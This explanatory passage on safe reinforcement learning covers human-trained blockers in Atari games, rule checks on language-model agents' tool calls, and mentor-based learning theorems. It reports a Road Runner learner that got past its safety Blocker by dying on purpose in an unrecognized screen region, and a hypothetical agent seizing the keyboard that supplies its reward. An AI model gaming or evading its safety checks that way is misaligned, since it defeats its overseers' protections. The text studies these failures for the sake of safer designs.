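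Without oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Learners with oversight caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still played well. In *Road Runner*, oversight reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which would still mean about 1,000 deaths in ten million frames.

An earlier version of the *Road Runner* Blocker failed. By dying at the right moment, the learner could repeat the first level and score more points than it could on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another way, in a part of the screen where the Blocker did not recognize the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. A low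 error rate on old examples had not ensured that the Blocker would catch new behaviour, because the search for reward led the learner to situations the Blocker had not been trained to handle.

Large penalties without blocking worked worse, and learners trained this way never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, a learner that had mastered the game still attempted a catastrophic action about once in 100 episodes, because further training made it forget what it had learned about such actions. The attempts stopped when the researchers switched off learning and random choice. A shield may therefore still be needed even after a long run of good behaviour.

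The labour of watching is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and by the number of examples the Blocker needs. For *Pong* this was

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours.

Once the learner had come to avoid most catastrophic actions, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples of these attempts would take 110 days. A person therefore has to watch a safer learner for longer to get each useful example. Saunders and colleagues estimated that supervising a learner in *Montezuma's Revenge* would take at least a year, because the learner might need 100 million frames to find all the dangerous ledges in the game.

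They also chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Someone who waited until the vehicle was visibly close to the cliff would step in too late, so the overseer has to account for the braking distance as accurately as the shield does.

Later work tries to reduce the human effort. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method for training real robots, a second program decides when to interrupt the robot, what to do instead and when to hand back control, while a person stays ready to take over in an emergency. The program learns alongside the robot's policy, so early in training the person is presumably still the main protection.

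### Checking the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling software tools, for example to change a booking or delete a file. Some of these calls cannot be undone. Several recent systems place a check between the agent and its tools, as a post-posed shield stands between a learner and its environment. *AgentSpec* (2025) provides a language for writing such checks as rules. People can write the rules themselves or approve rules that a program generates.

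Blocking a call can also help the agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses short programs to check a proposed call against the current contents of a database. On the benchmark it tested, these checks could raise the success rate by stopping wrong changes that would have made the task impossible to complete. Similarly, the vehicle cannot reach its destination if it drives off a cliff.

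Someone still has to write and maintain the rules. *NOMOS* (2026) automatically translates written policies into checks that decide within microseconds, without calling a language model. The checks rely only on tool outputs and what the user has said, never on the agent's claims. This is sensible because an agent that has misunderstood the situation would otherwise pass its mistake on to the check.

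A check that always gives the same answer to the same input can still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) acknowledges that its rules match the intended policy on its benchmark but have not been shown to cover all possible tools and sequences of calls. Alshiekh and colleagues can prove their shields safe because their model includes everything the environment can do. Nobody has a comparable model of everything an agent's calls to real software can cause, so these checks can guarantee that a call obeys the written rules, but not that it is harmless.

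Blocking an action also doesn't determine what the agent should do next, which is a reason to let a learner ask for advice instead of only stopping it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan before it calls any tool, and verifies the plan against the rules. If a later action is unsafe, the agent can return to the verified plan. The paper reports 1.7 times the average success rate of the best competing methods and no rule violations on its benchmarks. Checking the whole plan is closer to the safety game than checking one call at a time, because it can reject a first step that looks harmless but leads to a forbidden one.

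## Asking a mentor: what a learner cannot find out alone

A shield protects a learner only from the dangers in its model. Sometimes nobody can supply a model, and the learner cannot rule out any kind of environment in advance. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that such a learner will almost certainly be destroyed or incapacitated if it explores enough to be sure of eventually doing well. They propose leaving the exploration to a mentor.

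### Why the learner would have to try everything

The theorem applies to any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The environment may change over time, and nobody resets the learner. After any history of actions and observations, a policy's value V is its expected discounted reward from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. V* is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point.

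A learner is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense if, in every such environment, the gap V* − V goes to zero with probability 1. In the weak sense, only the average of this gap over time has to go to zero. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined both versions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* and proved that no deterministic agent can satisfy the strong one. A later agent called Inq, which explores at random, satisfies the strong version for the usual kind of discounting.

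Both standards are much weaker than sublinear regret, since even a wrecked drone meets them.

The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches 1. If a strongly asymptotically optimal learner acts in such an environment, any event E will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. E remains accessible as long as some recognizable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed plan of k steps would cause E with a probability above some fixed ε. If the learner is only weakly asymptotically optimal, E may remain accessible without happening, but only from situations that take up a share of the learner's time that tends to zero.

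If E is the learner's own destruction, the learner either destroys itself or loses every realistic chance of doing so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. For example, an autopilot that can no longer crash the plane is almost certainly no longer flying it. The term would not suit a chess program, which never had a chance of destroying itself.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose a drone has a switch that briefly cuts its motors in mid-air, and the learner stops using it after nine tries. There is a computable environment that matches the real one until the tenth try and then gives maximal reward forever. The learner's observations fit both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the imagined environment, the best available value is 1 whenever the learner could use the switch, but the learner's value stays well below 1, so it is not asymptotically optimal.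 An asymptotically optimal learner must therefore use the switch infinitely often, and the same argument applies to every other plan it could carry out.

If each use destroys the drone with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving N uses is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which goes to zero as N grows.

### How much this says about real learners

The theorem may not predict how real machines behave, because a learner could do well without trying everything if it were given some of what people already know. People are confident that the laws of physics will be the same tomorrow, and no engineer takes seriously a world in which the tenth motor cut brings endless reward. But a learner with this knowledge is safe only because somebody ruled out the strange environments beforehand, and the knowledge has to be right about the fatal actions. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could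 fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing out.

The theorem also puts no limit on how long an asymptotically optimal learner might survive. The learner could last longer than anyone needs it, so the theorem does not show that a robot with a ten-year working life is likely to destroy itself.

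It is also unclear why anyone should want asymptotic optimality. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal, because it may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Cohen and his colleagues illustrate this with a simpler agent that chooses between a first action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second, which gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is an even chance that the second action will never give a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.59, because there is a one in four chance that it already gives 1. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 per cent sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try would then be worth at most 0.46,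 less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent stops exploring, even if the second action would have given 1 from step 101.

This behaviour is sensible but does not guarantee safety. How much such an agent explores depends on its prior, and almost any behaviour, including reckless behaviour, is optimal under some prior.

The theorem does not rule out all safe exploration. Someone ordering an unfamiliar dish may not know whether they will like it but is confident that it will not kill them. SafeOpt explores in this way, so it is not guaranteed to find the best setting if that setting lies outside the region it can certify as safe.

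### Letting the mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to its mentor. Mentee has one prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. Before each step, it calculates how much it can expect to learn about both if the mentor takes over for various lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

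With probability 1, Mentee's chance of handing over to the mentor goes to zero, and its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The chance goes to zero because Mentee's priors contain only finite uncertainty, so it eventually has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor. Its value reaches the mentor's because Mentee then predicts the results of the mentor's policy accurately and would notice if its own policy earned less.

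The test of Mentee used a simulated 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 6.7 per cent of steps. A mentor can therefore be useful without being good at the task, but this one knew where every trap was.

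Mentee is not safe overall. When it acts on its own, it relies on its model of the environment, and a wrong model can lead it into a trap.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) is also cautious when it acts alone. It ranks its world models by the probability it assigns them and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then scores each policy by its lowest expected reward in any of these models and follows the policy with the highest score.

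Suppose a drone can choose between two routes and has three models of the world:

| World model | Probability | Value of fast route | Value of slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm air | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Gusts on the fast route | 8% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Power line across the fast route | 2% | 0 | 0.6 |

The fast route has an expected value of 0.87, so an ordinary learner takes it. With β = 0.95, a pessimistic agent keeps the first two models, which together have a probability of 98 per cent. The worst case for the fast route is then 0.7, so the agent still takes that route. With β = 0.99, it also has to include the model with the power line, so it takes the slow route. A pessimistic agent therefore avoids an unlikely disaster only if β is high enough.

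To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities. It calculates what that mentor would earn in that world and subtracts its own worst-case value. If the difference is larger than a random positive number, the agent asks. For example, if the sampled mentor would earn 0.85, the agent's worst case is 0.6, and the random number is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the difference is 0.25 and the agent asks with a probability of 12.5 per cent. If every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent always asks.

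The safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

the agent never causes E for the first time by an action of its own. Here w is the prior probability of one particular world model, which matches the true environment until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until E happens, observations cannot count against this model without counting equally against the truth. If β is high enough to keep the model in the agent's set, any policy that is about to cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either prefers another policy or asks the mentor.

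Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even be able to recognize it. This is a great advantage over a shield, which blocks only what its rules forbid. But the theorem requires that the agent's models include the true environment, and that checking whether E has happened take no more computing time and memory than the models are allowed.

The designer cannot calculate w without knowing the true environment, so choosing β is as hard as choosing SafeOpt's bound B. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk to 1 per cent requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the probability of the true model. It would also raise w, as long as E did not happen during that period.

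The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent too cautious to be the first to hit a power line may also never be the first to try a harmless shortcut. The probability that the agent never takes an action its mentor would never take approaches 1 as β approaches 1. The agent can still outperform the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. If the mentor chooses with equal probability between an action that has reward 1 and one that has reward 0.5, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run, however high β is.

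Cohen and Hutter also give an informal example of a harm that a designer might not think to forbid. A person rewards an agent by typing a number on a keyboard, and the agent's observations are consistent with its goal being either the number itself or the person's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent that considers both explanations would see little to gain, because seizing the keyboard would not satisfy the person. They use the example to motivate pessimism, not to prove that it solves the problem.

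The agent eventually earns at least as much as its mentor, and its probability of asking goes to zero. But nobody could run the general version on a computer, and both results hold only in the limit of an infinite run. Plaut and colleagues point out that such guarantees also compare the agent only with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position, even if the agent has already wrecked the drone.

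### A chance of catastrophe in every round

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues replaced beliefs about whole worlds with a measure of how similar two situations are. In each round, the learner sees an input x, such as the wind speed, and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what to do for that input. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run is the product of its payoffs, and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

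The learner never observes these payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. All its information comes from the mentor's answers. It can apply an answer to other inputs because of an assumption called local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where m(x) is the mentor's action for input x. Following the mentor's advice for a similar input x′ therefore adds at most L times the distance to the risk. This resembles SafeOpt's smoothness assumption, but the learner does not need to know L.

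Even under this assumption, learning can be impossible. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the learner's expected regret in the worst case approaches 1 as T grows. This means the learner almost certainly does not survive, even though the mentor certainly would.

The proof uses inputs drawn uniformly at random from the interval between 0 and 1, which it divides into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer about one section doesn't help the learner in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the learner may ask 100 questions in a million rounds. The wrong action carries a risk of at most one in 20,000. But the learner must guess in at least 99 per cent of the sections and is wrong about half the time, so its chance of surviving the whole run is about 4 in a million.

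### When to ask and when to act

The learner cannot succeed in the example with 10,000 sections because any pattern of correct actions is possible. Plaut and colleagues show that a learner can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. In that example, d is 10,000. For rules that say "fly if the wind is below a certain limit", d is 1, because no such rule grounds the drone in a light wind and lets it fly in a strong one.

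The inputs must also be spread out, so that no region is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If an adversary can pick the exact inputs, the theorem needs the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of simplicity, to be finite, and it is infinite even for simple threshold rules.

The learner keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. In most rounds, it picks a policy at random according to these weights and sees which action it proposes. The learner then finds the closest earlier input for which the mentor recommended that action. If that input is too far away, or if there is none, the learner asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to keep correcting the weights.

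Suppose the mentor flies a drone only in winds below 7.5 metres per second, and the learner asks when the nearest matching case differs by more than 1 metre per second. Leaving out the random questions, a run might start like this:

| Wind (m/s) | Proposed action | Nearest case with the same advice | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | fly | none | asks; the mentor flies |
| 3.6 | fly | 0.6 away | flies |
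| 9.0 | fly | 6.0 away | asks; the mentor stays down |
| 6.0 | fly | 3.0 away | asks; the mentor flies |
| 6.8 | stay down | 2.2 away | asks; the mentor flies |
| 7.7 | fly | 0.9 away | flies |
| 8.4 | stay down | 0.6 away | stays down |

At 6.8 the learner asks the mentor, because the mentor's advice in a similar case, at 6.0, was to fly, and the learner has no nearby case that supports staying down. At 7.7 it mistakenly flies when the mentor would not have. If L is 0.01 per metre per second, this mistake adds at most 0.9 percentage points to the crash risk in that round.

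The proof limits the number of such mistakes and the cost of each one. With n features describing the input, the expected regret is at most of the order of

(dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

and the expected number of questions is at most of the order of

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) · log T + Dⁿ),

where D is the largest distance between any two inputs. Take one feature that ranges from 0 to 1, a million rounds, and L, d and σ equal to 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total is 1 per cent. It asks about 100,000 questions. With ten features, the same formulas give a regret of 52 per cent and 720,000 questions.

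Including the logarithm would raise both bounds on questions above a million, which is more than one per round. The theorem therefore shows how the learner improves as runs get longer, but it is of little use for a run of this length. The total risk can fall in longer runs because a learner that plans for more rounds tolerates only smaller distances and asks more questions.

### Actions with lasting consequences

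In the wind example, the drone's actions do not affect the next day's wind. In a Markov decision process, the learner's actions affect which states come later, and it has to earn reward as well as survive. The 2024 paper left open whether a learner could do both while asking its mentor for help less and less often, when some actions are irreversible and nobody resets it. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that it could, under similar assumptions. Their proof has three steps, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

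They start with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and receives the correct answer after every round. If it makes at most R mistakes in k rounds, a version that receives the answer only in randomly chosen rounds, k on average out of T, makes at most R · T/k mistakes. For example, if the original makes at most 20 mistakes in 100,000 rounds, a version that receives an average of 100,000 answers over a million rounds makes at most 200. Mistakes have no lasting effect at this stage.

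The next step adds the rule that the learner asks the mentor in unfamiliar situations and acts on its own only when a matching case lies within a distance ε. Each mistake then adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe. Because ε can be chosen to shrink faster than the number of mistakes grows, the total added risk goes to zero.

The last step does not change the algorithm. Its safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, because the learner never sees the payoffs. The researchers can therefore choose payoffs that represent the probability of ending up in the kinds of states the mentor would reach. If the total added risk is at most r, the learner loses at most (T + 1) · r in reward, because the reward per step is at most 1. For example, if r is 0.001 and the learner takes a million steps, it loses at most about 1,000.

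This regret compares the learner with a mentor that starts from the same place and follows its own path, so a learner that has wrecked its drone cannot be counted as successful. In the hall with two doors, the learner has no earlier case to guide it, so it asks before opening either door.

Leaving out logarithms, the regret and the number of questions both grow like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Halving the average loss per step, or the share of steps on which the learner asks a question, takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and about four million times as many with ten. Plaut and his co-authors write that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires heavy computation over the whole class of policies, full observation of the state, and a perfect measure of similarity. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

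They guarantee that the learner does nearly as well as the mentor. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* gives a stronger guarantee in a smaller setting. According to Plaut and colleagues, the learner's reward approaches the optimum even if the mentor is mediocre, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the learner takes an action in a state only after it has seen the mentor take that action there.

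If a mentor chooses uniformly at random among ten safe actions, the learner has a 90 per cent chance of seeing the best one within 22 questions in the same state. It can then stop choosing at random. But this approach requires a finite number of states and a finite list of possible environments. A million states would take 22 million questions, and a robot outdoors rarely meets exactly the same state twice.

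### What the mentor has to be able to do

The mentor must be safe wherever the learner asks. A learner with no regret is exactly as safe as its mentor, so if the mentor runs a small risk in each round, that risk adds up for both over a long run. Plaut and colleagues (2024) suggest that it may be better not to use the learner for a task if no mentor is almost always safe at it.

A mentor can act safely without being able to recognize every danger. The people who blocked catastrophic actions in Atari games had to notice each one before it happened. Cohen and his co-authors think blocking is the better method when a person can do this, because it interferes less with the learner. But a complicated sequence of actions may be dangerous without looking dangerous. A mentor who would fail to stop the learner from carrying out such a sequence can still be a safe guide if the mentor would never carry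 it out.

In all these models, the mentor answers before the learner has to act. A drone controller that acts 50 times a second leaves 0.02 seconds for an answer, which is too short for a person. The learner could ask earlier, while there is still time to brake, or hover until the answer arrives. To rely on hovering, someone must already know that it is safe, which is the kind of knowledge a seed set contains. The mentor could also be a program that is known to be safe but performs poorly.

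New situations are the hardest case. The distance rule makes the learner ask when an input is unlike any the mentor has already answered, and some of those inputs will be new to the mentor too. A pilot who has never flown in freezing rain may confidently give a wrong answer. None of the guarantees covers this mistake, because Plaut and colleagues measure regret against whatever the mentor would do, and Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem excludes events that the mentor causes.

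The learner also has to notice that a situation is new. Suppose the drone measures wind speed but not ice on its rotors. A flight with icy rotors in a wind of 3 metres per second looks just like an earlier safe flight, so the learner flies without asking the mentor. Local generalization fails because two identical inputs carry very different risks. Plaut and colleagues compare their assumption about distances to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

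Cohen and his co-authors describe how parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck, while the child learns which dangers to avoid for life. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a learner without a mentor might also become cautious after harm it can recover from, just as someone who gets serious but not fatal food poisoning may be more careful with food afterwards. Their current model does not allow this, because the learner finds out about danger only from the mentor's answers.
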